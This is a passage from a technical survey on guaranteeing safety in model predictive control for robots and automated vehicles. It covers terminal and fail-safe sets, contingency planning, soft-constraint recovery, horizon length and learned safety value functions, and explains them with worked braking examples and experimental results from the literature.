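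This is still not enough for lasting safety, because the disc around the person keeps growing and eventually covers every place the robot could stop. The second condition therefore requires a safe set in which the unknown constraints can never be violated, such as a car parked in an emergency lane or a robot arm at rest. A pedestrian could walk into the parked car, but the model has to exclude this, so the condition reflects a decision about who is responsible for a collision. Batkovic and colleagues prove recursive feasibility under both conditions, the standard MPC assumptions and a feasible start.

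In one of their simulations, a vehicle tried to follow a reference moving at 4 m/s, with an obstacle 20 m ahead that disappeared after 15 s. The vehicle could brake at only 1 m/s² and planned 2 s ahead, so requiring each plan to end at rest limited its speed to about 2 m/s. The safe controller never reached the reference speed, but it stopped in time. Two other controllers had the same horizon but no safe set, and they penalised violations instead of forbidding them. Both ran past the obstacle's position.

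In a second simulation, a two-joint robot arm avoided a moving obstacle whose predicted region grew with time. The arm slowed almost to a stop, backed away and resumed its task once the obstacle had passed. Solving each planning problem took 235 ms on average, although the controller needed a new action every 30 ms. Batkovic and colleagues had not optimised the code for speed.

### Fail-safe trajectories in traffic

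A car that had to avoid every position other vehicles could reach during its whole intended trajectory would hardly move in dense traffic. A common solution is to plan an intended trajectory based on the most likely behaviour of other vehicles, and a fail-safe trajectory that must stay clear of every position they could reach. In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Magdici and Althoff keep an emergency manoeuvre available that stops the car. In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff plan fail-safe trajectories in real time. The car follows an intended trajectory only after the system has verified it, and switches to the fail-safe trajectory if the intended motion becomes dangerous.

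The verification compares occupancies, the areas that vehicles could cover at each moment. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) defines an automated car as safe if its occupancy never overlaps with anyone else's, and demonstrates the method in test drives. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour supplies an intended and a fail-safe trajectory, and the system checks the fail-safe one against the worst-case occupancies of others.

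A fail-safe trajectory also has to end in a terminal set. Pek and Althoff developed such sets for road traffic and call them invariably safe sets. The time to compute a conservative approximation of one grows only linearly with the number of other road users, so the car can recompute its terminal set as traffic changes. *SanDRA* computes its fail-safe solutions in parallel with the rest of its planning.

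These predictions usually assume that others obey traffic rules, since a driver who may do anything can reach almost any nearby position. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls this guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others follow the rules. If a driver runs a red light, the system has to enlarge the predicted failure set, and the stored fail-safe trajectory may pass through the added region. Hsu and colleagues note that filters that narrow their predictions after observing how a particular person behaves also usually lose the guarantee of permanent safety, unless the designer makes further assumptions about human behaviour.

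### Two futures with one first action

Contingency MPC, the branching planner from the intersection example, can also prepare for a sudden event such as a parked car's door opening. In its simplest form, it optimises a nominal trajectory that ignores the event and a contingency trajectory that must stay safe if the event happens. The two share only their first action, $u_0$, which the robot executes.

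*Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems* (Alsterda and Gerdes, 2021) gives a small example of the performance lost because of the shared action. A point moves one unit per step towards a hurdle ten steps away, which may spring up to a height of 1. The controller chooses how far the point climbs at each step to minimise the sum of the squared climbs. A robust controller, which plans for the worst case, makes the point climb 0.1 per step from the start.

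The contingency controller gives weight $P$ to the trajectory that clears the hurdle and $1-P$ to the one that ignores it. The shared climb appears in both trajectories, so its total weight is 1. After that, the nominal trajectory stays level, while the contingency trajectory spreads the remaining climb over nine steps. The total cost is

$$u_0^2 + P\,\frac{(1-u_0)^2}{9}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \quad u_0 = \frac{P}{P+9}.$$

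The table shows the effort in two cases: the hurdle turns out to be harmless after the first step, or it springs up then.

| Weight $P$ | First climb | Effort if the hurdle is harmless | Effort if it springs up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 25% | 0.027 | 0.0007 | 0.106 |
| 100% (same as robust) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The contingency trajectory has to clear the hurdle whatever the weight $P$, so a poor choice of $P$ makes the motion less efficient but not less safe. Alsterda and Gerdes simulated many approaches in which the hurdle had a 10% chance of springing up at each step. A weight of about 25% gave the lowest average cost. Even with a weight of zero, the contingency controller performed better than the robust controller until the probability of the hurdle springing up exceeded 84%.

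Sharing one action is enough only if the robot will notice the event by the next step. If it needs $m$ steps, the trajectories must share $m$ actions, and the best shared climb becomes $P/(10 - m + mP)$ per step. With $P = 25\%$ and five shared actions, the robot climbs 0.04 per step and wastes an effort of 0.008 if the hurdle is harmless, about eleven times as much as with one shared action. Better sensors that detect the event sooner therefore reduce the wasted effort. With ten shared actions, the two trajectories are identical and the robot follows the robust plan.

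Alsterda and Gerdes also tested the method on a two-tonne research car travelling at 12 m/s past a parked car whose door could open 1 m into its path. With a weight of 25%, the car had moved about 11 cm from the centre of its lane by the time the door began to open, and then steered around the door. With a weight of zero, it stayed on its path until the door moved, then swerved and reached its steering rate limit.

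The controller was given the door's location and maximum opening speed, 2 m/s, in advance. At that speed, the door takes half a second to open fully, while the car covers 6 m. If the door could open instantly, the car would have to keep clear of the door's full range of motion from the start.

The uncertain event can also be a change in the dynamics, like the wet floor. In *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019) drove a Volkswagen GTI through a snow-covered bend that might be icy. The nominal trajectory used a friction coefficient of 0.25 and the contingency trajectory used 0.10. When the bend was icy, ordinary MPC followed the centre of the lane and slid off the road. No manoeuvre could have prevented this once the car was on the ice. Contingency MPC had approached on a wider line and crossed the edge of the road by only 20 cm. Planning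 the contingency trajectory as well raised the average solving time from 4.5 to 11 ms.

Contingency planning reduced the damage here but did not keep the car within its limits. The controller could only steer, and Alsterda and colleagues acknowledge that slowing down might have been the simplest solution. The controller's linear tyre model also sometimes predicted more grip than the ice could provide.

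When there are several hazards, the planner can add a trajectory for each, an extension Alsterda and Gerdes leave to future work. Even with separate trajectories for a door opening and an oncoming car drifting across the line, the robot might not be able to handle both at once, so the planner would need a third trajectory for the combination.

### When no safe plan is left

If no plan satisfies the constraints, the planner can relax them with slack variables and look for the least harmful plan. For the crate 3 m ahead, that plan is to brake fully.

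Soft constraints alone do not guarantee a return to safety, because the total violation may not shrink from one cycle to the next. Suppose the best plan violates a constraint by 0.3 five steps ahead. At the next cycle, the rest of that plan contains the same violation, now four steps ahead. The total has not decreased, so the usual proof that the robot is making progress fails.

The progressive tightening in the predictive control barrier function of Wabersich and Zeilinger makes the total shrink. If $c(x) \le 0$ describes the permitted states, their method computes

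$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{\text{PB}}(x_k) = \min_{u,\,\xi}\quad & \alpha_f\, \xi_H + \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} \|\xi_i\| \\
\text{subject to}\quad & c(x_{i|k}) \le -\Delta_i + \xi_i, \quad h_f(x_{H|k}) \le \xi_H, \quad \xi_i \ge 0,
\end{aligned}
$$

along with the dynamics and motor limits. Here $\xi_i$ are the slacks, and the margins $\Delta_i$ increase from zero along the plan. In one example the margin grows by 0.005 per step. A slack of 0.3 five steps ahead then becomes 0.295 when the same state is four steps ahead, because the required margin is smaller. So the penalty falls even if the planned motion stays the same.

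A plan may also end outside the terminal set. The terminal barrier function $h_f$ is at most zero inside the terminal set, and from any state in a region around the set, some action reduces $h_f$. The robot can therefore extend such a plan by one step that ends closer to the terminal set.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that a filter whose constraints are loosened by these slacks brings the robot back towards a set of states from which it can satisfy all the tightened constraints. The proof relies on these assumptions:

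- The model is exact, and no further disturbances occur during the recovery.
- The terminal set satisfies even the strictest of the tightened constraints.
- The weight $\alpha_f$ is large enough for progress towards the terminal set to outweigh any new violation at the end of the plan.
- The robot starts in the recovery region, where $h_{\text{PB}}(x) \le \alpha_f \gamma_f$. The number $\gamma_f$ is a level of $h_f$ up to which some action still reduces it.
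- The solver finds the smallest total penalty at every cycle.

A new constraint can break the second assumption. If the designer computed the terminal set offline and an obstacle now overlaps it, the recovery may lead the robot towards the obstacle. The planner then needs a new terminal set and barrier function before the guarantee applies again.

The guarantee also has no deadline and doesn't cover damage along the way. After the robot hits the crate, the model would let the robot pass through it and back out, which is impossible in reality.

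Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the method on a simulated car that should stay within 2 m of the centre line and within 45° of the road's direction. They started the car at the extreme points of the recovery region, outside these limits, and it returned to the safe set every time. The method's horizon was 50 steps of 0.05 s.

One way to construct the terminal barrier function is to linearise the dynamics around a steady state, then check the result on the full nonlinear model. This check requires globally solving an optimisation problem that may be nonconvex. Running the solver from many random starting points makes a missed counterexample unlikely but does not rule it out.

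The name "predictive control barrier function" can refer to different methods. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (He, Alan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a filter that simulates a backup policy and keeps its constraints hard, so the recovery guarantee does not apply to that filter.

The designer also has to decide which violations matter most, since the solver only compares the numbers it receives. In the ice experiment, Alsterda and colleagues penalised leaving the road ten times as heavily as exceeding the car's stability limits, so the controller let the car slide more to keep it closer to the road.

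## What a short horizon misses

A plan can end in a terminal set only if the robot can reach that set within the horizon. The solver has a fraction of a second to compute each plan, so planners usually look ahead only a few seconds, and sometimes less than one second.

### Late alarms and low speed limits

The robot again moves at $v = 4$ m/s with brakes that deliver $a = 2$ m/s², so it must start braking 4 m from the wall. Suppose its monitor has a horizon of $T$ seconds and no terminal condition. The monitor then accepts any state from which the robot can stay clear of the wall for the next $T$ seconds. The plan that covers the least ground is full braking, so the monitor raises the alarm only at a distance of

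$$d_{\text{alarm}} = vT - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 \qquad \text{for } T \le v/a.$$

If the robot brakes fully from there, it reaches the wall exactly $T$ seconds later, at a speed of $v - aT$. The last column of the table shows what happens if every plan must instead end at rest.

| Horizon | Alarm without a terminal condition | Speed at the wall | Top speed if plans must end at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.75 m | 3 m/s | 1 m/s |
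| 1 s | 3 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 3.75 m | 1 m/s | 3 m/s |
| 2 s | 4 m | 0 m/s | 4 m/s |

With a horizon of 1 s, the monitor is too lenient if it has no terminal condition. Adding the simplest terminal condition makes it too strict, which would limit the robot to 2 m/s even in an empty hall. In the row for 1.5 s, the alarm comes only 25 cm too late, which would be easy to overlook in testing, but the robot still hits the wall at 1 m/s.

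*Dual Stress* (2026), which studies monitors for MPC navigation, expresses the same problem as a deadline. It divides the deceleration needed to avoid contact by the maximum the brakes can deliver. Once this ratio exceeds 1, braking alone can no longer prevent contact, and an alarm counts as actionable only if it comes at least 0.1 s before that point. For the robot and the wall, the ratio is 4 m divided by the remaining distance, so an actionable alarm must come while the robot is at least 4.4 m from the wall. With a 1 s horizon, the alarm comes a quarter of a second after this deadline.

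The same problem can arise without a longer stopping distance. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* includes a small simulation with a five-step horizon and no terminal set. The first five planning problems have solutions, but the fifth plan ends on the edge of the permitted region, and the sixth problem has no solution.

In navigation experiments, a short horizon can greatly reduce a planner's success rate. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* tested a planner that only keeps its predicted positions a set distance from obstacles. Its success rate fell below 20% at a horizon of five steps, while a planner with a learned terminal constraint had a success rate up to 52 percentage points higher than the best planner without one. *Integrating Flow Matching and Model Predictive Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) varied the maximum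 horizon in simulated obstacle courses, with ten runs per scenario. At 1.8 s, the controller could not always find a feasible plan. At 2.2 s, one obstacle layout was still difficult. At 3.8 s, the controller succeeded in all ten runs of every scenario but one, where it succeeded in nine.

### Changed conditions change the horizon

The horizon needed for stopping is $v/a$, so it depends on the floor. On the wet floor, where $a = 1$ m/s², the robot needs a 4 s horizon instead of 2 s.

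This limits the main advantage of MPC. Suppose the designers chose a horizon of 2 s, which is exactly right on a dry floor, and the robot notices the wet floor in time and puts the correct deceleration into its model. Without a terminal condition, the monitor now raises the alarm at

$$4 \cdot 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 \cdot 2^2 = 6 \text{ m},$$

although the robot needs 8 m to stop. It hits the wall at 2 m/s. That is better than the 2.8 m/s with the outdated value function, but the model was correct this time and the robot crashed anyway. If plans must end at rest, the same horizon causes false alarms at any speed above 2 m/s.

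An engineer can lengthen the horizon without adding variables by making the steps longer. Twenty steps of 0.2 s cover 4 s. But at full speed the robot then moves 0.8 m per step, so a planner that checks for collisions only at the steps could plan a path through a narrow post.

Another option is to use a long horizon only for the plan that needs it. *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses separate horizons for its nominal and contingency trajectories, which share their first action. The designer picks the nominal horizon for good tracking. The contingency horizon has to be long enough for the robot to reach a safe equilibrium, so its length depends on the robot's dynamics and motor limits.

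A planner can also replace the stop with a condition that is easier to meet. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) calls a complete stop at the end of the horizon "overly restrictive" and requires only that the car could still brake safely from the last planned state. The stopping distance accounts for reaction time and the time the brakes take to build up force. For the robot and the wall, this condition is $d \ge v^2/(2a)$, which is correct at any horizon if $a$ is up to date. Most robots have no such formula, so *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) computes a value function to use as the terminal condition.

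### What a longer horizon costs

Each additional step adds unknowns to the planning problem. In the example of the robot and the wall, each step has two state variables and one action, so a 2 s plan with 0.1 s steps has 60 unknowns and a 4 s plan has 120. Computing time often grows faster than the number of unknowns, and by the time a slow solver returns a plan, the robot has already left the state the plan was computed for.

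The predictions also get worse as the horizon grows. If the brakes deliver 1.9 m/s² instead of the predicted 2, the robot is 5 cm past its predicted position after 1 s of braking, 20 cm past it after 2 s and 80 cm after 4 s. The disc around a person who may walk at up to 2 m/s grows to a radius of 8 m in 4 s. A planner with a worst-case guarantee has to leave room for both. A longer horizon can therefore make the monitor reject more plans over conflicts several seconds away that will probably never happen.

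*HumanHalo* (2025) presents a planner for flight near people, with a safety condition derived from reachability analysis. The robot stayed safe at every horizon tested, but with 20 steps it flew slowly and conservatively, taking 7.5 s to reach its goal. Longer horizons shortened the flight up to a point, after which they mostly added computation, and 40 steps was a good compromise. In another test, the person's velocity drifted from the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s. Only the reachability-based methods remained free of collisions, although all the safety-aware methods had performed about equally well with a perfect forecast.

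### A horizon that follows the traffic

A robot does not always need to plan equally far ahead. *Conflict-Predictive Variable Horizons in Multi-Drone Distributed Model Predictive Control* (Mümken, Schwung and colleagues, 2026) simulates drones that swap places by flying through the centre of a shared airspace. Each drone plans its own path and lengthens its horizon only when it expects a conflict. To predict conflicts, each drone extends its neighbours' recent paths as straight lines and computes when each neighbour will come closest. The new horizon is just long enough to cover the furthest predicted conflict. The further ahead an encounter is, the closer the neighbour must come for it to count as a conflict, since distant forecasts are less reliable and the drone will repeat the test at the next step.

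The horizon varied between 4 and 10 steps of 0.1 s, or 0.4 to 1 s. The drones fly at up to 3 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s², so they need 1 s to stop from full speed. The longest horizon covers exactly that time, and the shortest covers less than half of it.

| Eight drones in a 20 m cube, 20 runs | Always 4 steps | Variable | Always 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the 0.8 m separation limit | 2 | 0 | 0 before the time limit |
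| Closest approach | 0.776 m | 0.81 m | 0.83 m before the time limit |
| Finished within 500 s of computing | Yes | Yes, 290 s on average | Never |

The variable horizon averaged between 4.1 and 4.5 steps across all scenarios. Always using 10 steps took 4.5 to 8.6 times as much solver time per step as the variable horizon, although the horizon was only a little over twice as long. With four drones in the large cube, the variable horizon needed less total computation than the short one (38 s against 98 s) because the drones resolved their conflicts earlier. In a cramped 5 m cube, it needed up to 2.7 times as much computation as the short horizon and kept the drones no further apart.

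Mümken and colleagues prove that planning stays feasible for any horizon in the permitted range, even if every conflict forecast is wrong, and conclude that a bad forecast reduces efficiency but never safety. The proof's weak point is its explicit assumption that each drone's planning problem has a solution at every horizon of three steps or more.

The fixed four-step horizon meets that requirement, but two of its runs still broke the separation limit. If the forecast missed every conflict, the variable horizon would also stay at four steps.

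### Replacing the long plan with a probability

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, keep the planning horizon short and account for the more distant future in a single number. Let $\Psi_k$ be the probability that a car under a nominal controller will stay in its lane over some long period, given what it currently believes about the road's friction. The designer chooses an acceptable probability $1-\varepsilon$, and each action must satisfy

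$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Psi_{k+1}] - \Psi_k}{\Delta t} \;\ge\; -\gamma\,\big(\Psi_k - (1-\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the target is 0.9, $\gamma = 1$ and a step lasts 0.2 s. At a probability of 0.95, the action may lower the expected probability by at most 0.01. At 0.85, it must raise it by at least 0.01. The constraint applies only to the current step, so the MPC horizon can be much shorter than the period that $\Psi$ covers.

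The experiment used a simulated car with 12 state variables on icy roads, with a target of 0.9 and 30 runs. It compared the controller with the certificate to an adaptive MPC controller and to one that adds constraints on the car's stability. Both comparison controllers became less safe as the horizon got shorter. They kept the car in its lane with a horizon of 20 steps but not with 10 (2 s). The controller with the certificate stayed above the target at every horizon. Computing time rose with the horizon for all three controllers, so the certificate saves computing time by making a short horizon usable.

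A separate test kept the horizon at 10 steps and varied the road, the car's initial belief about friction, the measurement noise and the permitted deviation from the lane centre across 108 configurations. In 71 of them, every method had a safety probability below 0.3, and the researchers classed these as infeasible. In the other 37, the certificate gave a much higher safety probability than the comparison methods at similar speeds. The infeasible configurations matter because the guarantee requires the car to start in a state that is already safe enough. The guarantee is also an average over possible runs, so it does not rule out a run in which the probability drops well below the target.

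Estimating $\Psi$ still requires a long look ahead, using either many parallel simulations during operation or a model prepared in advance. A model prepared in advance can go out of date like any other stored function, except when the change is in something it takes as an input, such as friction.

### Looking further ahead at corrections

The standard predictive safety filter minimizes only the correction to the first action, so it intervenes late and can cause chatter (rapid changes in input) even with a long planning horizon. Chatter can also undermine the safety guarantee, because the bounds on the model's error may not hold when the input changes that quickly.

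Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, add up the corrections over the next $M$ steps:

$$\min_{u_{0|k},\dots,u_{H-1|k}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} w_i\, \big\| u_{i|k} - \hat{u}^{\text{task}}_{i|k} \big\|^2.$$

The filter obtains the future proposals $\hat{u}^{\text{task}}$ by simulating the task policy on the model. In the experiments, the weights $w_i$ shrink by 15% per step. The filtering horizon $M$ is separate from the planning horizon $H$, and the constraints don't change, so the same proof of recursive feasibility applies.

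In the example of the robot and the wall, braking at 2 m/s² for 2 s gives a total squared correction of $2^2 \cdot 2 = 8$. Braking at 1 m/s² for 4 s also stops the robot and gives a total of only $1^2 \cdot 4 = 4$, but the robot has to start braking 8 m from the wall instead of 4 m. A filter that counts enough future corrections therefore brakes earlier and more gently.

The task policy commanded a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, to follow a path that went 0.75 m beyond the permitted region on each side. All the filters had a planning horizon of 10 steps. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 steps.

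| Filter | Rate of change of the input | Largest correction | Steps corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M = 1$ (standard) | 30.3 | 0.46 m | 76 |
| $M = 2$ | 23.2 | 0.45 m | 81 |
| $M = 5$ | 13.7 | 0.42 m | 175 |
| $M = 10$ | 6.2 | 0.30 m | 194 |
| Standard, with a penalty on input changes | 15.9 | 0.44 m | 299 |

With $M = 10$, the quadrotor's swing near the limit shrank from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm, but the filter intervened more than twice as often, though more gently. In simulation, solving took about 7%, 22% and 60% longer for $M = 2$, 5 and 10. The penalty on input changes also reduces chatter, but it interferes with fast movements that are safe. The multi-step filter did not interfere with these movements.

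The method needs a task policy that it can simulate, so it can't be used with a human at the controls. If the policy is learned, training it with the filter in place can also reduce chatter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) traces chatter to policies that are unaware of the filter and keep proposing the same unsafe actions. It proves that training a policy with the filter and then deploying it with the same filter need not reduce performance. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) did this with predictive safety filters and found less chatter, no constraint violations during training, and faster learning.

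### Giving up the terminal condition

Sometimes a planner ends in a safe set although no constraint requires it. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, achieve this with the cost function. Their controller plans $N$ steps at normal cost and then a tail of further steps whose cost counts $\lambda$ times. Around the target lies a region $\Omega$, where the tail costs at most $\beta$ before weighting. Each step outside $\Omega$ costs at least $\ell_{\min}$. They show that if the best plan is outside $\Omega$ after $N$ steps, it was outside all along, so it must cost more than

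$$N\ell_{\min} + \lambda\beta.$$

Any lower-cost plan the solver finds must reach $\Omega$, so the usual proof of recursive feasibility applies. A larger $\lambda$ extends the guarantee to more states, but only to those from which the robot can get close to the target within $N$ steps. The argument also requires a cost that rises as the state moves away from the target, which a predictive safety filter lacks because it penalises only departures from the task policy.

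*Policy Library CBF* gives a more practical reason for leaving out the terminal condition. When a robot discovers its surroundings as it moves, engineers may be unable to construct a valid terminal set from what it currently sees. In one of the paper's simulations, a delivery robot is in a narrow hospital corridor with stretchers coming towards it at 3 m/s. The robot's top speed is 2.85 m/s, so it cannot outrun them, and if it stops, it blocks their way. The states in which the robot is at rest and clear of obstacles therefore do not form a safe set. The robot has to get into a side room, and it learns which rooms it can reach only as it drives.

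From the current state, the filter simulates a library of fallback policies, such as stopping, swerving in various directions or entering a nearby room. It discards those that violate a constraint within the simulated period. Each remaining policy yields a set of permitted actions, as in a backup control barrier function. The filter picks the policy with the largest set and applies the action in that set closest to the one the task policy proposed. The fallback policy itself usually does not run.

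The table gives failure rates over 100 simulated trials per scenario, including the few hospital runs that timed out. One comparison filter uses the same library but picks the policy that needs the smallest correction. Another does the same but also requires terminal sets, which the researchers had verified for the original conditions.

| Scenario | Simulated period | Policy Library CBF | Smallest correction | Smallest correction, terminal sets | Best filter with one fallback |
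|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital corridor | 7.2 s | 14% | 99% | 100% | 86% |
| Motorway with black ice | 3 s | 0% | 34% | 0% | 14% |
| Drone in a warehouse | 4 s | 0% | 82% | 85% | 68% |
| Drone among 48 moving spheres | 0.75 s | 0% | 16% | 84% | 1% |

The two filters that look for the smallest correction differ mainly in whether they use terminal sets. Terminal sets helped on the ice, did a great deal of harm among the spheres and made little difference elsewhere, so these results don't show that they are useless. Most of the improvement comes from how the filter picks a policy. Looking for the smallest correction keeps the hospital robot on its route until it is too late to reach a room, which is the same weakness the standard predictive safety filter has. Preferring the policy that leaves the most freedom makes the robot act sooner. The scenarios also favour the method, since the researchers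 designed them so that changing conditions would invalidate the fallbacks.

The size of the library matters too. If some policy would keep the robot at least half a metre from every obstacle, then any policy whose trajectory stays less than half a metre from that one is also safe. The robot therefore needs a denser library to get through tighter gaps. In the warehouse, failures fell from 8% with 4 escape directions to none with 64, while computing time rose only from 13 to 23 ms per step. A mixed-integer MPC planner, which chose among the same manoeuvres while optimising the trajectory, failed in 73% of trials and took 688 ms.

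The method also ran on real robots. A small rover drove between waypoints for three minutes among three walking people, with a 3 s horizon. A quadrotor with a 1.5 s horizon completed two flights, one among 10 moving virtual obstacles and the other among 12. Its onboard computer took about 32 ms per step.

The guarantee is weaker than with a terminal set. A successful check shows that, if the model and current map are right, the robot could switch to one fallback policy now and satisfy the constraints for the simulated period. It does not show that any policy will pass the next check. If none does, the filter runs the one with the largest margin, with no guarantee that it will satisfy the constraints. The paper establishes recursive feasibility only for libraries of policies with valid terminal sets, under further technical conditions and with dynamics and constraints that do not change.

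On the black ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.25, a car moving at 10 m/s needs at least 4 s to stop, but the filter looked only 3 s ahead. A simulation of full braking could therefore pass the check although the car would hit an obstacle a moment later, just like the robot 3.5 m from the wall. The car avoided this in all 100 trials because it could change lanes. On a single-lane road, the filter would need a longer horizon or a terminal condition.

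## Combining a short horizon with a safety value function

A plan that covers only the next second can still account for everything after it. The planner has to require that the last planned state has a non-negative safety value:

$$V(x_{H|k}) \ge 0.$$

The terminal set is then the maximal safe set, so wherever the plan ends, some policy can keep the robot safe from there on.

For the robot and the wall, the condition is that the final distance is at least the final speed squared divided by $2a$. Suppose the robot brakes fully for the whole horizon of $T$ seconds and is still moving at the end. It has then covered $vT - \tfrac12 aT^2$ and slowed to $v - aT$, so the condition becomes

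$$d - vT + \tfrac12 aT^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(v-aT)^2}{2a} = \frac{v^2}{2a} - vT + \tfrac12 aT^2.$$

The terms with $T$ cancel, leaving $d \ge v^2/(2a)$. At 4 m/s, with braking at 2 m/s², the minimum distance is 4 m whether the horizon is 0.1 s or 2 s. The value function removes two problems the robot had with a 1 s horizon, which were that it braked a metre too late without a terminal condition and could drive at only 2 m/s when its plans had to end at rest.

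If $V$ is exact, a filter that checks it one step ahead keeps the robot in the same set as a longer plan would, so the longer plan adds no safety, but it does help with the task. The filter corrects an action only when the robot is about to leave the safe set, whereas the planner can compare whole trajectories that end inside the set and choose the one that minimizes the task objective.

The proof of recursive feasibility is the same as for any other terminal set, with the value function supplying the terminal policy.

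### Tests on cars and robot arms

In *Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Jordana and colleagues (2025) compared an MPC controller with and without this constraint. Their first system was a simulated car with four state variables, which had 2 s to drive to a goal among obstacles. They computed its value function beforehand on a grid of 3.75 million points.

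| Horizon | Success with the value constraint | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 100% | 80% |
| 0.2 s | 100% | 90% |
| 0.4 s | 99% | 98% |

The constraint reduced performance only slightly. With a 0.2 s horizon, the constrained controller had the lower cost in 46% of trials. Extending its horizon to 0.4 s still improved its driving, and raised the cost in only about 10% of trials.

The second system was a simulated arm with 12 state variables that had to carry a cup of coffee past an obstacle without spilling it. That is too many variables to compute the value function on a grid, so Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate it. The arm succeeded in 11 of 15 trials with the constraint and 3 of 15 without it.

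*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* continues this work with a seven-joint Flexiv arm with 14 state variables. In simulation, the arm moved a heavy object past a cylinder with reduced motor torque. The paper also compares the method with a safety filter that corrects ordinary MPC using the same learned value function. The table gives the share of 100 runs without a collision.

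| Horizon | Value-constrained MPC | Ordinary MPC | Ordinary MPC with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 s | 80% | 53% | 80% |
| 0.32 s | 81% | 70% | 83% |
| 0.40 s | 84% | 81% | 88% |
| 0.48 s | 84% | 83% | 90% |
| 0.60 s | 88% | 84% | 82% |

The constraint helped most at short horizons, as the theory predicts, but the filter was about as safe as the constrained controller. The constrained controller stayed further from the obstacle than the filter did, and its solver needed roughly half as many iterations. Each plan still took longer on average, about 30 ms, because the solver evaluated the network and its gradient at every iteration.

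On the real arm, with a 0.6 s horizon and a virtual obstacle, the constrained controller was safe in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 3 for ordinary MPC and 4 for the filtered version. The payload weighed 7.5 kg, although the value function assumed 6.8 kg. The paper reports that this mismatch made no difference, but that is hard to judge from ten trials that all used the heavier load.

### Filtering random samples

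Some planners don't use a constrained solver at all. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) simulates many random variations of the current plan and averages them, giving more weight to the cheaper ones:

$$u_j^* = u_j + \frac{\sum_{k} e^{-S^k/\lambda}\,\delta_j^k}{\sum_{k} e^{-S^k/\lambda}}.$$

Here $u_j$ is the planned action at step $j$, $\delta_j^k$ is the random change to it in sample $k$, and $S^k$ is that sample's total cost. A smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to the lowest-cost samples. Engineers usually handle obstacles by adding a large collision penalty to the cost. In a tight corner, most or all of the samples may crash, leaving few or no good ones to average.

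*DualGuard MPPI* (Borquez, Raus and colleagues, 2025) runs every simulated trajectory through a safety filter with a precomputed HJ value function. Whenever a trajectory reaches the edge of the safe set, the filter replaces the random action with the safest one, so every sample stays safe and contributes to the average. A second filter checks the action the robot is about to execute, because the average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe. For example, if half the samples swerve left around a post and half swerve right, a robot following the average may drive straight into the post.

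They tested the method on a simulated car that crossed a 10 m square with 40 obstacles at a constant 2 m/s. Each figure is a percentage of 100 runs, and the remaining runs timed out.

| Controller | Goal reached, 1,000 samples | Collisions, 1,000 samples | Goal reached, 60 samples | Collisions, 60 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 49% | 50% | 11% | 89% |
| Collision penalty and output filter | 80% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
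| DualGuard | 99% | 0% | 96% | 0% |

The output filter alone prevents collisions, so filtering the samples improves performance rather than safety. The difference was smaller for a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and noisy actuators. It reached its goal in 75% of runs with DualGuard and 68% with a penalty and an output filter, and it never collided under either method.

On a real miniature racing car, DualGuard averaged 1.10 m/s, compared with 1.03 to 1.04 m/s for the other controllers that stayed on the track. Two controllers that relied only on penalties ran off the track at a tight corner. DualGuard took 2.5 ms of the 20 ms control cycle to generate and evaluate 1,000 samples, while the others took less than 2 ms.

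### When the terminal set is only approximately right

A learned terminal set can be wrong in two ways. It can include states from which failure is unavoidable, in which case a valid plan can end in one of them. It can also leave out some safe states, which can break recursive feasibility as well as make the robot more cautious.

Suppose a network has learned the correct safe set for the robot and the wall, except that it leaves out all speeds between 1 and 1.5 m/s. Every state in the learned set is still safe. But when the robot has to brake fully, its speed falls by 0.2 m/s per step, and its plan ends in the gap for two or three cycles in a row. During those cycles the planning problem has no solution, although the robot is in no danger.

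In 72 of the arm's 83 simulated failures in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, the solver could not satisfy the terminal condition even though the arm was still inside the learned safe set, and the arm later collided. This may be partly because the constraint is hard for gradient-based solvers. The true value function has kinks, so a network that imitates it can change rapidly from one state to the next. The usual precaution is to require a value slightly above zero (0.05 in these tests). This excludes some unsafe states that would otherwise be accepted, but it also shrinks the terminal set, which can make the solver unstable, according to the paper.

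Better training data can reduce the errors. Random samples rarely include the most important states, where the robot can only just avoid failure. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) compute trajectories that barely stay safe and add them to the training set. They use the resulting value function in a filter for a racing car, where the extra samples speed up training and reduce failures.

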